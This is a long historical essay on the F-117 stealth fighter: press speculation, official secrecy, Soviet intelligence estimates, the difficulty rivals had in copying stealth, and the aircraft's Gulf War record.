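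The press called the aircraft the F-19. The Pentagon had skipped from the F/A-18 to the F-20, and people assumed the missing number belonged to the secret fighter. Tom Clancy put an F-19 in his 1986 novel *Red Storm Rising*, and the Testor company sold a 12-inch plastic model. Time reported that the makers claimed the model was 80 percent accurate and that it sold well among the Lockheed workers who had worked on the real aircraft.

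The model was smooth and rounded and looked nothing like an F-117. The mistake was reasonable, because Newsweek had explained in September 1980 that designers made an aircraft stealthy by removing flat surfaces and sharp corners, and that one plan called for a shape like a manta ray. Removing flat surfaces helps when they face a radar, but Lockheed had tilted its flat panels away from the radar. Outsiders who reasoned correctly from the physics got the shape wrong because they did not know that Lockheed's software could not handle curves.

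### The crash near Bakersfield

At about two in the morning on 11 July 1986, Major Ross Mulhare's F-117 crashed in the mountains 15 miles northeast of Bakersfield, California, killing him. Earlier losses had happened inside the closed Nevada ranges, but this crash started a 150-acre brush fire in a national forest. About 100 civilian firefighters had contained the fire by eight o'clock, two hours before a convoy of Air Force vehicles arrived.

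The Air Force declared the site and the airspace above it a "national security area." Guards with M-16 rifles kept reporters at least four miles away, and officers ordered the local authorities to say nothing. But one firefighter who had already come within a quarter of a mile told a reporter he had seen only a black spot on the hillside.

The order of silence did not extend to Congress. An investigator on Dingell's subcommittee, which was already looking into Lockheed's missing documents, said the aircraft was "clearly the F-19," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Jet Believed to Have Crashed*. Citing Sweetman's book, the newspaper said the fighters were believed to operate from Nellis and Tonopah. It also mentioned reports that two to four F-19s had crashed before. In fact, one F-117 had crashed before, or three aircraft counting the two Have Blue demonstrators.

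The armed guards alone did not prove that the aircraft was a stealth fighter. The Air Force had been almost as secretive in April 1984, when Lieutenant General Robert Bond died in a crash in Nevada. Some people guessed that he had been flying a stealth aircraft, but Pentagon sources soon disclosed that he had been in a Soviet MiG. Mulhare's father told reporters that his son trained other pilots "by flying like the Soviet pilots fly," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accident Board Pursues Mysterious Air Force Crash*. This description fits the MiG squadron at Tonopah better than the F-117 group.

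Later that summer the Washington Post, citing defense sources it did not name, reported that the Air Force had about fifty stealth aircraft in service and ready for combat. Within days the Sacramento Bee described the facilities at Tonopah. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the real number was about half the Post's figure. Lockheed had been delivering about eight aircraft a year since mid-1982, which would give a little over thirty by then, though some may not have been combat-ready. The Post's figure was therefore at least 50 percent too high and perhaps double the real number. But the Post was right that the aircraft had already entered service, which was more important than the exact count.

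Other publications still treated the matter as open. In November 1986, *Stealth in the Nick of Time*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described the first operational stealth aircraft as yet to arrive. It discussed whether the Air Force would have to keep its new bombers in hangars to hide their shape from Soviet satellites, and how crews could train without exposing the planes to photographers near the base. The F-117 group had been dealing with both problems for four years.

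### How the A-7s gave the unit away

A second pilot, Major Michael Stewart, died in an F-117 on the Nellis range on 14 October 1987. The base released only his name and home base, though it would normally have announced his wing too. But Pentagon sources told reporters that he had been flying an F-19, according to the Associated Press' *AF Gives Few Details on Crash of Secret Plane* (1987).

An A-7 crashed soon afterward, and reporters discovered that its pilot belonged to the 4450th Tactical Group, which they had already identified as Mulhare's unit. The group apparently flew the last A-7s in the active Air Force, and several experts speculated publicly that pilots who could fly the stealth aircraft only at night were using the A-7s to practice attacks by day.

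The A-7s that the group flew as cover helped to expose it. An A-7 on a runway was unremarkable in 1981, but by 1987 the aircraft was so rare that its presence identified the unit.

The table sets the main press claims against the facts.

| | What the press reported | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Name | F-19 | F-117A |
| Maker | Lockheed, in Burbank | Lockheed, in Burbank |
| Shape | Smooth and curved, as in the Testor model; perhaps like a manta ray | Flat panels, with swept wings and a V-shaped tail |
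| Number | Sweetman, May 1986: at least 50. Washington Post, mid-1986: roughly 50. Associated Press, October 1987: about 50 | About half the Post's figure in mid-1986, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine; 52 delivered by November 1988 |
| Base | A corner of the Nellis range, and Tonopah | Tonopah; the group's official home was Nellis |
| Status | Schemmer, 1980: in or near production. Washington Post, 1986: combat-ready. Associated Press, 1987: believed to be undergoing tests | First flight in June 1981; ready for war from October 1983 |

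Press estimates of the number of aircraft barely changed from 1986 to 1988, staying at about fifty. That was much too high at first, but it became nearly right as Lockheed delivered more aircraft.

### Did officials lie about it?

After the Post's story in August 1980, General Richard Ellis, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers, asked his superiors to "discredit the story." Brown testified that he rejected the idea because deceiving the public was wrong and would not work. He pointed out that the Soviet embassy read Aviation Week and the Post closely.

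Brown and Perry still gave answers that were true but incomplete. At the press conference, a reporter asked about a published claim that three stealth test aircraft had crashed because of their unorthodox shape. "The report is incorrect," Perry said. Lockheed had lost two. When another reporter asked whether there had been two crashes, Brown repeated that the report was incorrect and then refused to discuss the test program.

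Officials seem to have refused to comment on the F-117 rather than deny that it existed. Sweetman wrote in May 1986 that the Pentagon "bluntly refuses to acknowledge" the aircraft. Two months later, the Los Angeles Times reported that the Pentagon and Lockheed had consistently declined to comment on it. The Associated Press' *Stealth Jet Unveiling Canceled* reported that the Pentagon's spokesman went back to official secrecy in October 1988, after the Pentagon canceled a planned unveiling at the last moment. None of these reports quotes an official denying that the United States had a stealth fighter. Reporters would probably have dug up a flat denial after November 1988, because it would have been embarrassing by then.

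The government did tell some lies about stealth. The best-reported case is a disinformation program that Aviation Week described in March 1986. It covered 15 to 20 projects, including the stealth fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). Time's *Sorry, Wrong Numbers* added that the Pentagon had been falsifying technical data on stealth and other projects for more than two years, misleading Congress and the public as well as the Soviet Union. Four senators took the matter to the Senate intelligence committee.

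Other stories have weaker support. According to The X-Hunters, a hobbyist site, air traffic controllers on the night of Mulhare's crash had been told they were tracking A-7s. This is plausible because it matches the group's cover story. Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon spread UFO disinformation to protect classified projects* says the Pentagon encouraged UFO stories to hide the F-117, among other programs. War History Online's *The US Air Force Panicked When Its Top-Secret Stealth Fighter Crashed* claims that the Air Force replaced the wreckage near Bakersfield with pieces of an old F-101 fighter, but this claim needs better evidence.

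Refusing to comment is safer than denying that a program exists, because a single photograph can prove a denial false. If a spokesman had said in July 1986 that there was no stealth fighter, reporters would have had good reason to distrust his later statements once they learned the truth. For this reason, the House Armed Services Committee's investigators recommended refusing to comment and quoted Sam Rayburn, a former Speaker of the House: "Nobody can ever blame you for something you didn't say."

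Refusing to comment protects a secret only if officials also refuse to comment on false claims. On the day of the Bakersfield crash, senior Air Force officials denied a false rumor that the aircraft was a stealth bomber, but declined to comment when reporters asked whether it was a stealth fighter. Anyone who compared the two answers could guess that it was.

Brown thought that "no comment" on a spectacular story amounted to confirmation. The investigators replied that the Soviet Union could plan more confidently around an official statement than a rumor. The F-117's later history partly supports both. Refusing to comment did not stop the stories, but 15 months after the Bakersfield crash the Associated Press still wrote that the aircraft were "believed to be undergoing tests."

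### What a newspaper reader could have known at the end of 1986

A careful reader could have been about 95 percent sure that Lockheed had built a stealth fighter and that the Air Force was flying it. Schemmer's article of 1980, the congressional inquiry into Lockheed's documents and the crash all pointed to it, and they came from largely separate sources. The Pentagon's answers after the crash fit too. (This percentage and the ones below are rough judgments, and hindsight makes them easier.)

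A reader at the time could reasonably have been perhaps 85 percent confident that the aircraft was based at Tonopah, because Sweetman had named the site and the Sacramento Bee had described what was there. The reader should have been less confident, perhaps 70 percent, that the aircraft was ready for war. The main evidence for that was the Post's unnamed sources, and a well-informed Air Force magazine was still writing as if no stealth aircraft were in service.

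The figure of fifty aircraft deserved much less trust. Sweetman and the Post both printed it, but they may have heard the same rumor, in which case the second report did not confirm the first. A sensible reader would have concluded only that there were dozens of aircraft.

Readers had no good reason to believe any picture of the aircraft. The artists were guessing, the model's makers could not show that they had seen the real aircraft, and Aviation Week had reported that the Pentagon was planting false technical data. The newspapers published nothing reliable about how well the F-117 evaded radar.

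## What did the Soviet Union know?

Soviet intelligence officers could read the newspapers, and they also had satellites, spies and physicists. By the end of 1986 they had strong reason to believe that the United States was flying a stealth fighter. It is much harder to establish whether they had found the squadron independently or knew how well the aircraft worked.

Most of the public evidence comes from CIA analysts, who were estimating Soviet knowledge from the outside. The evidence from the Soviet side is more limited, and includes a physicist's published theory, his later remark that Soviet designers paid it little attention, and some writing by Soviet officers worried about American technology.

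### A Soviet theory for an American aircraft

In 1962 Pyotr Ufimtsev, a scientist at the Moscow Institute of Radio Engineering, published *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*. (The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* gives 1966, but Richelson, who published the American translation, gives 1962.) The Soviet authorities did not classify it. In 1971 the U.S. Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, which studied other countries' weapons and science, translated it. The translation was more than 200 pages of mathematics.

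Ufimtsev had solved a problem that anyone predicting a radar echo faces. A radar wave sets electric currents flowing in an aircraft's skin, and those currents radiate the echo. A simple method called physical optics treats each illuminated patch of skin as part of an endless flat sheet, which makes the current easy to calculate. This works well when a panel faces the radar, but near a panel's edge the current differs from that on an endless sheet.

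Ufimtsev calculated the difference. He treated each short stretch of edge as part of an infinitely long wedge, a shape for which physicists already had an exact solution. He then subtracted the current that the simple method gave. What remained was an extra current that runs along the edge and dies away quickly with distance from it. The returning field is the sum of the two parts:

E_total = E_surface + E_edge

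An aircraft's radar cross-section is proportional to the square of the total field, which combines the waves scattered by its surfaces and edges. These waves can strengthen or cancel each other. Suppose the surfaces alone would give the aircraft a cross-section of 0.001 square meters, and the edges alone would give it the same. If the two waves arrive in step, the field doubles and the cross-section is 0.004 square meters. If they arrive exactly out of step, they cancel and the cross-section is zero. To predict the echo, an engineer has to know the strength of both waves and how far out of step they are.

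On an ordinary aircraft this hardly matters, because other reflections are much larger than those from the edges. By the standard formula, a flat plate one meter square has a cross-section of about 14,000 square meters when it faces a radar with a wavelength of 3 centimeters. If the plate tilts by 30 degrees with two of its edges still square to the radar, the cross-section falls to about 1 square meter at most, nearly all of it from those two edges. If the plate also turns so that none of its edges is square to the radar, the cross-section falls below a hundredth of a square meter. Lockheed both tilted the F-117's panels and swept its edges, so its engineers were working in the conditions where the simple method is least reliable.

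Denys Overholser, a mathematician and radar specialist at Lockheed, saw that the company could use the Soviet work. Rich recalled in his memoirs, which Richelson quotes, that Overholser explained to him how to calculate the radar echoes from a wing's surface and edge separately, then combine them into an accurate total. Rich called it "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology."

With the theory, Lockheed could predict how a given shape would appear on radar, but the theory did not cover which shape to choose, how to make the coating, or how to keep such an awkward aircraft in the air.

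### Why Soviet designers did not use it

Ufimtsev later moved to California to teach. The Moscow Times reported that he shrugged when he heard what Lockheed had done with his work and said, "Senior Soviet designers were absolutely uninterested in my theories." He seems not to have known until then that the F-117 was based on his book, which was publicly available in Moscow, and the Soviet government may not have known either.

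Weak computers are probably not a sufficient explanation. A 1983 national intelligence estimate, excerpted in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put the technology available for future Soviet weapons about five years behind the West's. That is roughly where the West had been in the mid-to-late 1970s, when Lockheed designed Have Blue. The average may hide a wider gap in computers, but if it is anywhere near right, Soviet designers in 1983 could have attempted what Lockheed had done, had they wanted to.

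The way the Soviet Union chose its weapons probably mattered more. According to a CIA overview from September 1986, reprinted in Haines and Leggett's *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Union, 1947-1991* (2001), the Soviet weapons industry preferred simple, low-risk designs built from standard components and existing technology. Semiskilled workers had to be able to make them in long production runs on general-purpose machines, and improvements came as small upgrades to weapons already in service. The F-117, a faceted aircraft that mechanics had to putty by hand before each mission, was nearly the opposite of such a design.

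Soviet leaders also had less reason to want a stealth aircraft. They had spent heavily on the air-defense missiles that led DARPA to study stealth, and Soviet designers would have had to persuade the same leaders to pay for an aircraft whose success implied that those missiles could be beaten.

### What Soviet officers wrote

By the mid-1980s the Soviet military was discussing stealth in print. *Krasnaya Zvezda* ("Red Star"), the newspaper of the Soviet armed forces, ran an article headlined "Why the Pentagon Needs 'Invisibility' and 'Stealth.'" It complained that Washington openly described stealth as a possible tool of "economic attrition," meaning that it would force the Soviet Union to pay for new defenses. The complaint was fair, since Air & Space Forces Magazine, which quoted the Soviet article in November 1986, argued in its own article that stealth would force Moscow to buy a new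 generation of air-defense systems, at great cost and at first with little effect.

The magazine also quoted an interview in which Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, one of the most senior Soviet officers, warned of a "qualitative leap" in conventional weapons. Ogarkov did not mention stealth. The magazine was sure he had it in mind, but that is doubtful because he said the weapons would be "incomparably more destructive," which fits accurate long-range missiles better than an aircraft that is hard to see.

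Ogarkov had worried about American technology in general for some time. In a 1982 book, when he was chief of the General Staff, he wrote that "stagnation" in developing new kinds of weapons was "fraught with serious consequences." That June the Israeli air force, using American equipment, destroyed Syria's Soviet-built missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley and shot down more than 70 Syrian aircraft without losing one, by The Moscow Times' count. The newspaper's writer thought the battle stunned the Soviet military more than anything Reagan said. None of the Israeli aircraft was stealthy. Soviet officers therefore had good reasons to fear American air power whether or not they had heard of the F-117, so their alarm is poor evidence of what they knew about it.

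Published Soviet writing also may not show what Soviet intelligence knew. An intelligence service that had found a secret American squadron would have wanted to hide the discovery, so it would have been very unlikely to appear in the armed forces' newspaper.

### The CIA's study of February 1984

In January 1983 John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, recorded that he had asked for a paper on Soviet stealth technology. The resulting study, *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction Applicable to a Future Stealth Program* (1984), used information available up to 1 November 1983, six days after the F-117 unit became ready for combat. The CIA has released the study's key judgments and withheld most of the rest.

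The analysts were certain that the Soviet Union had no stealth program in the 1970s, by which they meant a program that combined shaping with absorbent materials to produce a truly low-observable vehicle. For 20 years Soviet engineers had used absorbent materials or paint on submarines, aircraft and the reentry vehicles that carry nuclear warheads, with modest success. Soviet publications suggested that their scientists understood the theory about as well as American scientists did, but Soviet practical results fell short of the best American work. Ufimtsev's experience fits this gap between theory and practice well.

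The analysts thought that the Soviet Union had probably intensified its research in the early 1980s "because of the obvious high US interest in this area," and might already have begun to develop something. They cite no direct evidence for this in the released pages, and seem to have reasoned that any competent rival would react to what US officials had been saying since August 1980. If they were right, Brown's press conference may have done more than any stolen document to start a Soviet program.

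They also predicted that within the decade the Soviet Union would probably deploy some existing aircraft and cruise missiles with a coating that cut their radar cross-section from the front by a factor of ten. A bomber's cross-section would fall to about 1 square meter. By the fourth-root rule, a radar that had detected the bomber at 200 kilometers would now detect it at about 112. That could be an advantage in some engagements, but the reduction was far smaller than what Lockheed had achieved.

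Such aircraft would look almost the same as before, so American satellites might miss the change. The CIA's analysts warned that a full Soviet stealth program "could be well along before we become aware of it." At the time, the United States was keeping its own stealth squadron in closed hangars in Nevada. The released pages don't show that the CIA's analysts considered whether their Soviet counterparts had the same problem.

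Some people at the CIA almost certainly knew about the F-117. The office that wrote the study had been giving direct support to American stealth programs since 1980. In November 1983 that support included an analysis of the Soviet threat to "an Air Force Tactical Air Command Program," according to a memo in Richelson's collection. Tactical Air Command ran the F-117 unit, so the program was probably the F-117. But because of secrecy within the agency, the analysts who assessed Soviet knowledge may not have known about the plane themselves.

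### The estimate of 1985

The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Stealth* (1985) followed with a broader assessment. It was a special national intelligence estimate, issued on behalf of all the American intelligence agencies. The board of agency heads approved it on 26 June 1985. The CIA's catalogue dates the 30-page document 4 July, though Richelson gives August.

The board had agreed to limit distribution, and even people with high clearances had trouble getting a copy of the estimate. The Defense Intelligence Agency submitted a list requesting 50 copies for the Defense Department after "much prodding," according to Julian Nall, the national intelligence officer for science and technology. Nall (1985), in *Distribution of SNIE on the Soviet Reactions to Stealth*, recommended cutting this to 37. Ten of the 13 copies he cut were for the Defense Intelligence Agency itself, which had asked for 20.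 He also removed the Army's planners because the estimate did not deal with Army stealth.

The caution made sense because the estimate covered how well Soviet early-warning radars, fighters, missiles and guns might cope with stealthy aircraft, and what Soviet engineers might do next. A Soviet officer who obtained it would have learned which Soviet systems worried the Americans. But the agencies wrote it to assess future Soviet reactions rather than what Moscow had already found out, and they ended it with a list of intelligence gaps.

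Two years later the agencies were a little more definite about the Soviet Union's own stealth aircraft. According to the CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Late 1990s* (1987), the Soviets "appear to have a program" to develop a stealth fighter and a stealth bomber. The agencies did not expect the fighter before the mid-1990s and thought the bomber would most likely arrive around 2000.

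### The memorandum of August 1988

The most direct American judgment on what Moscow knew is in the CIA's *US Stealth Programs and Technology* (1988), a ten-page memorandum about how the Soviet Union used the Western press. It came three months before the Air Force acknowledged the F-117. The CIA's online catalogue dates it 1 July, but the printed collection gives August, and according to its text, it uses information available up to 1 August.

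In the summary, on page 169 of the collection by Haines and Leggett, the analysts wrote that the Soviet Union "likely" had a good understanding of American stealth programs and technology. They also wrote that the special access controls around those programs had reduced the amount and quality of militarily significant reporting in the press. A reader could quote the summary selectively to argue either that the secrecy had failed or that it had worked.

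The two statements are compatible because they concern different things. The analysts attributed the Soviet Union's good understanding to technology acquired from the West, its own research, and its reading of the press. The access controls mainly affected the last. The analysts believed that most press articles on stealth technology just repeated well-established techniques that had already appeared in technical journals and books. A Soviet engineer could learn the principles from such articles without learning how the F-117 performed, how many there were, or where they were based.

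The analysts also thought that bad journalism helped protect the programs. Reporters mixed facts with their own analysis, which probably kept the programs "shrouded in mystery" and kept false rumors alive, such as the rounded F-19 of the plastic model.

But press reports could help a spy even when their technical details were wrong. According to the memorandum, Soviet officials probably used articles to guide their covert collection. An intelligence officer who read the 1985 Wall Street Journal article that named Lockheed's plant in Burbank would have known where to look for employees with debts. Brown had refused to name any contractor in 1980 for much the same reason.

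It is hard to know how much weight to give "a good understanding", because an analyst has to know a secret to judge how well a rival understands it. The CIA had asked for more clearances in 1984, and by 1988 these analysts may have known a great deal about the F-117. If they did not, they could not tell a good Soviet understanding from a poor one. They also did not claim, at least in the summary, to have a Soviet document that described the aircraft.

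Their other conclusion, that the Soviet Union "may be at the prototype stage" of its own stealth program, was weaker still. They compared Soviet acquisitions and press coverage with the usual length of a Soviet weapons program to estimate when the Soviet Union had probably started and how far it should have got by 1988, so the phrase doesn't mean that anyone had seen a prototype. According to The National Interest, the Russian aircraft maker Sukhoi did not unveil a stealth fighter prototype for another two decades. The Soviet collapse may have stopped an earlier one, so the analysts were not necessarily wrong about 1988.

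### Trade magazines and technical papers

The open press was the easiest source of information for the Soviet Union to use, and the best documented. In Soviet writing on stealth, 40 percent of the references to American and European press reports were to Sweetman's work, according to The National Interest's account of the 1988 memorandum. The CIA blacked out half a page of the memorandum after the first mention of his name.

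Soviet readers who trusted Sweetman would have been fairly well informed, except about the number of aircraft. But the 40 percent figure counts citations in published work, so it cannot show how much Soviet intelligence relied on him. Soviet military authors routinely credited information to the foreign press, partly because they could not cite their own intelligence services in public.

Unclassified technical work also worried the CIA. In a letter the CIA has since released, its deputy director thanked James Beggs, the head of NASA, for his willingness to limit Soviet-bloc access to "sensitive but unclassified" NASA publications and software. The letter concerned aerospace technology in general, but NASA was one of the places where Fuhs had lectured on radar cross-section in 1982. His lectures would have been a convenient introduction for a Soviet engineer who didn't know Ufimtsev's work.

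### Spies and middlemen

The 1988 memorandum describes a well-funded Soviet effort to acquire Western technology, aimed primarily at American defense contractors and their overseas affiliates. The Soviets used spies, exploited international trade agreements, and worked through "trade diverters," middlemen who buy restricted goods and reroute them to customers barred from buying them.

According to the CIA's 1984 study, some technology useful for stealth had already reached the Soviet Union. The analysts expected such transfers to help most with absorbent materials, because progress there came largely by trial and error. This partly answers Somerlot's argument that a sample of the material is of little use to a rival. A sample could have spared Soviet engineers some failed attempts at making the material, though it would not have taught them to build an F-117.

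Two espionage cases in southern California involved stealth directly, and neither seems to have exposed the F-117. William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft, sold classified documents between 1978 and 1981 to Marian Zacharski, a neighbor who worked for a Polish trading company and for Polish intelligence. Bell received more than $100,000 for documents on several missiles and radars, including a "quiet" radar for the B-1 and the stealth bomber. The FBI caught them in June 1981, the month the F-117 first flew.

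A quiet radar's transmissions are hard for an enemy to detect. This helps a stealthy bomber, because transmitting can give the aircraft away even if its radar echo is faint. The documents could have helped Soviet engineers detect or copy that radar. They would have been much less useful against the F-117, which carried no radar.

The second man, Thomas Cavanagh, worked on stealth at Northrop, which was building the B-2. He was deep in debt, and in late 1984 he tried to sell documents to the Soviet Union for an initial $25,000. He gave them to FBI agents posing as Soviet officers, so Moscow presumably got nothing from him. The agents arrested him that December, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison in 1985.

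These are only the cases that the FBI solved, so we can't infer much from them about how many others there were. Cavanagh failed because the FBI found him before Soviet intelligence did. A more careful engineer with the same debts might have succeeded, and the hundreds of documents missing at Lockheed are consistent with that. By mid-1980 Perry had also given more than a hundred members and officials of Congress access to information about stealth, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Many people could therefore have talked even before the F-117 flew.

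### What satellites could add

In April 1962, a CIA officer suggested photographing Groom Lake from space. He was not yet sure that Soviet satellites could take pictures, and his memo, in Richelson's collection, refers to what Soviet analysts could deduce "should Sputnik 13 have a reconnaissance capability." Two years later, the CIA wrote a memorandum on the Soviet reconnaissance satellite program. By the time the Air Force built Tonopah, its planners had to assume that Soviet satellites would photograph every new building.

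The F-117s stayed in their hangars by day, and satellite pictures of a closed hangar are hard to interpret. In February 1986 an industry newsletter claimed that American satellites had spotted a Soviet aircraft on the ground that some analysts believed was a stealth fighter prototype, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Stealth' Plane Believed Spotted*. Nobody confirmed the claim. If the story was true, American analysts had trouble identifying even an aircraft they could see.

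Satellite images were more useful when combined with press reports. In 1984, rows of individual hangars at a remote airfield had many possible explanations. In 1986, after American newspapers had linked the stealth fighter to Tonopah, Soviet analysts could use the same hangars to check the story and count them to set an upper limit on the size of the fleet.

Air & Space Forces Magazine warned in 1986 that if a stealth bomber flew regularly past civilian air traffic control radars, someone might eventually piece together an identifiable signature from the recorded echoes. The F-117 ran the same risk in principle, because it flew outside the closed range. But a Soviet agent would have had to obtain the radar recordings and know which faint echoes to study.

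### Had Moscow identified the squadron at Tonopah?

It is about 90 percent likely that by the end of 1986 someone in Soviet military intelligence had marked Tonopah as the probable home of a stealth squadron. This rough estimate is based almost entirely on the fact that American newspapers had named the base that summer.

From October 1983 to mid-1985, the press offered little beyond rumors, so Soviet intelligence would have needed its own source. The construction at Tonopah was visible from space, but it had other plausible explanations. The chance that the Soviets had identified the base as home to a stealth unit by mid-1985 is probably below 50%.

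American officials acted as if the F-117 still had secrets to protect. The Air Force nearly used it in the April 1986 raid on Libya but did not because, according to Rich's memoirs, Weinberger was reluctant to reveal it. Weinberger may have known from intelligence reports that the Soviet Union still knew little about the aircraft, or he may have preferred not to help the Soviets learn more.

Soviet behavior doesn't show what the Soviet Union knew, either. In the released key judgments of the 1987 estimate, the CIA said Soviet air defenses were improving mainly against low-flying bombers and cruise missiles, with new surface-to-air missiles and with fighters that could attack targets below them. It mentioned no program there aimed at stealthy aircraft. But such weapons take many years to develop, so the Soviet Union would have been deploying the same ones in 1987 even if it had known everything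 about the F-117 since 1983.

Any written record of what the Soviet Union knew would probably be in the archives of the KGB and the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service. Russia has kept those archives largely closed. A dated record placing the squadron at Tonopah would show when Moscow had found it, but not whether Soviet air-defense officers knew the angles and frequencies at which their radars had the best chance of detecting an F-117. Those details would have been more useful to the officers than the squadron's location.

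## Did knowing about stealth let others copy or counter it?

Whatever Soviet intelligence learned about the F-117, the United States was the only country with stealth aircraft in service until 2017. That year China commissioned the J-20, 34 years after the F-117 unit became ready for war. Russia's stealth fighter, the T-50, first flew a year before the J-20, but the Russian air force did not receive a production aircraft, renamed the Su-57, until December 2020.

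| | Date | Years since Brown confirmed stealth (August 1980) | Years since the F-117 was ready for war (October 1983) | Years since the acknowledgment (November 1988) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-50 first flight | January 2010 | 29 | 26 | 21 |
| J-20 first flight | January 2011 | 30 | 27 | 22 |
| J-20 enters service | Fall 2017 | 37 | 34 | 29 |
| Su-57 enters service | December 2020 | 40 | 37 | 32 |

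Hiding the F-117 added at most five years to the 34-year American lead. Even if rivals could do nothing about stealth until the Pentagon acknowledged the aircraft, they would have started only five years earlier if it had done so in October 1983. The true figure is probably much lower, because Brown had already announced that stealth worked.

The table also overstates how long a rival would need to match an F-117. The J-20 and Su-57 are supersonic fighters, closer to the F-22, which the United States put into service in 2005. China was 12 years behind the F-22. A country that wanted a slow, faceted night bomber could presumably have built one sooner.

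China did not start the J-20 program until the late 1990s, and then took about 20 years to put the aircraft into service. Lockheed took five years to go from its development contract to a working F-117 squadron.

### Why stolen plans are hard to use

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that latecomers had an advantage in building battleships but no longer have one in building stealth fighters. Many scholars of international relations have assumed that latecomers have this advantage in weapons technology generally, because they can copy what works and skip the leader's mistakes. But copying is easy only if the latecomer already has the industry to use what it learns, and if the leader's knowledge can spread to other countries. Gilli and Gilli think the growing complexity of weapons has made both conditions harder to meet.

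A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. Every new component can interfere with those already there. Among n components, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

so 300 components form about 45,000 pairs and 300,000 form about 45 billion. Most of these pairs never affect each other, but the arithmetic shows why problems can multiply much faster than parts.

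To solve such problems, a country needs what the Gillis call absorptive capacity, meaning laboratories, test ranges, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects. Much of this is too specialized to borrow from civilian industry. On a stealth aircraft, three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil the radar signature, and car factories don't need to work that precisely.

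The Soviet Union faced this obstacle when it tried to make its submarines quieter. The Walker spy ring helped it learn how the U.S. Navy made quiet propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. The Gillis treat this as evidence for their argument. However, in the early 1980s the Soviet Union illegally bought suitable machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, so a rival can sometimes buy the capacity it lacks.

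Tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down, is harder to buy. The F-117 was so unstable that without its flight-control software it "could not even taxi straight." That software drew on more than twenty years of work by dozens of people. About fifty engineers designed the aircraft, and many more refined it, so a spy who recruited one of them would have learned only a fraction of what the team knew.

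Even the United States has lost knowledge of this kind. When it tried to remake Fogbank, a classified material used in its nuclear warheads, it had kept few records and nearly all the experts had left. Gilli and Gilli report that the country needed ten years and more than $90 million to succeed.

The Gillis tested their argument by comparing two attempts to copy a rival's weapon. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany copied it within three to five years, despite limited access to British know-how. China had much more access to foreign know-how on stealth. According to the Gillis, Chinese hackers gained access to some 50 terabytes of data on Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs for stealth fighters. China also recruited engineers who had worked for Western aerospace companies.

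Yet the J-20 still had serious flaws in 2019. It was too easy to detect from the sides and rear, and its engines were weak even though China had spent about $22 billion on engine development between 2010 and 2015. The Gillis calculated that China had saved only 14 to 20 percent on the cost of each aircraft, but the prices they cite, $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30 percent. Their description of the J-20 is also out of date, because China has since put its own engines in production J-20s. In November 2024 it displayed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A.

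### What theft and wreckage may have saved

China probably had help developing the J-20, because it started far behind the United States and still took about as long as American companies took to develop the F-22, roughly 20 years. Those companies began the F-22 with the F-117 already flying, while China had only built combat aircraft to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. The Gillis, by contrast, take the similar development times as a sign that copying saved China little time.

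Several American assessments conclude that foreign technology helped China improve its weapons. USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony given in 2014 to a congressional commission on China, named better manufacturing and access to foreign technology, partly through espionage, as the main reasons for the improvement. James Anderson, a former acting under secretary of defense, believes that espionage saved China time and resources on the J-20, according to The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter*. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, but lists the difficulty of copying advanced systems as a limit on this strategy.

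The known intrusions that the Gillis cite came about a decade after China launched the J-20 program, and the last came in the year of the plane's first flight. By then its designers had chosen its shape, so the stolen files can't explain the basic design. For the same reason, the J-20's flaws don't prove that a full set of American plans would have been useless to China at the start.

The political scientist Robert Farley raised other objections, which the Gillis answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). He doubted that *Dreadnought* and stealth were comparable, and pointed out that China was still ahead of everyone except the United States. That is a problem for the Gillis' argument, because Russia had much more experience of designing fighters and still put its stealth aircraft into service three years after China. Espionage might explain China's lead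 over Russia, but so might its military spending, which rose about tenfold between 1991 and 2017, from $23 billion to $228 billion.

China may also have learned something from the F-117 that Serbia shot down in 1999. The Gillis state that China obtained the aircraft just as the J-20 program was starting. General John Jumper, who led the Air Force's combat command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would be "very, very hard to duplicate" a stealth aircraft from the pieces. He had an obvious interest in playing down the loss, but the J-20's shape gives his claim some support, because it looks nothing like an F-117. The wreckage would have been more useful for studying coatings, where a sample can save some trial and error.

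Taken together, the evidence suggests that theft shortened China's program by some years, but China still had to do most of the engineering itself.

### The F-117 over Iraq

In principle, an enemy needs much less knowledge to counter a stealth aircraft than to build one. The F-117 first saw combat in Panama in December 1989, but Panama had no radar defenses. Iraq did, and when the Gulf War began in 1991, it had known for more than two years that the aircraft existed.

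This did not help the Iraqis much. F-117s flew about 1,300 combat sorties without loss or damage, according to a 37th Fighter Wing record that the U.S. Department of Defense (1996) released. On the first night, 29 of them hit 26 high-value targets.

The record is less conclusive than it looks. Across all types of aircraft, the coalition flew about 65,000 combat sorties and lost 38 aircraft to Iraqi action, according to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997). At that average rate, 1,300 sorties would have produced

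1,300 × 38 / 65,000 ≈ 0.76 losses

If losses were independent, a fleet of ordinary aircraft would have had about a 47 percent chance of losing none. The expected number of aircraft lost or damaged is about 1.7, which gives about an 18 percent chance that none would be hit. Two older aircraft, the F-111F and the B-52, also had no combat losses, although Iraqi fire damaged eight of them.

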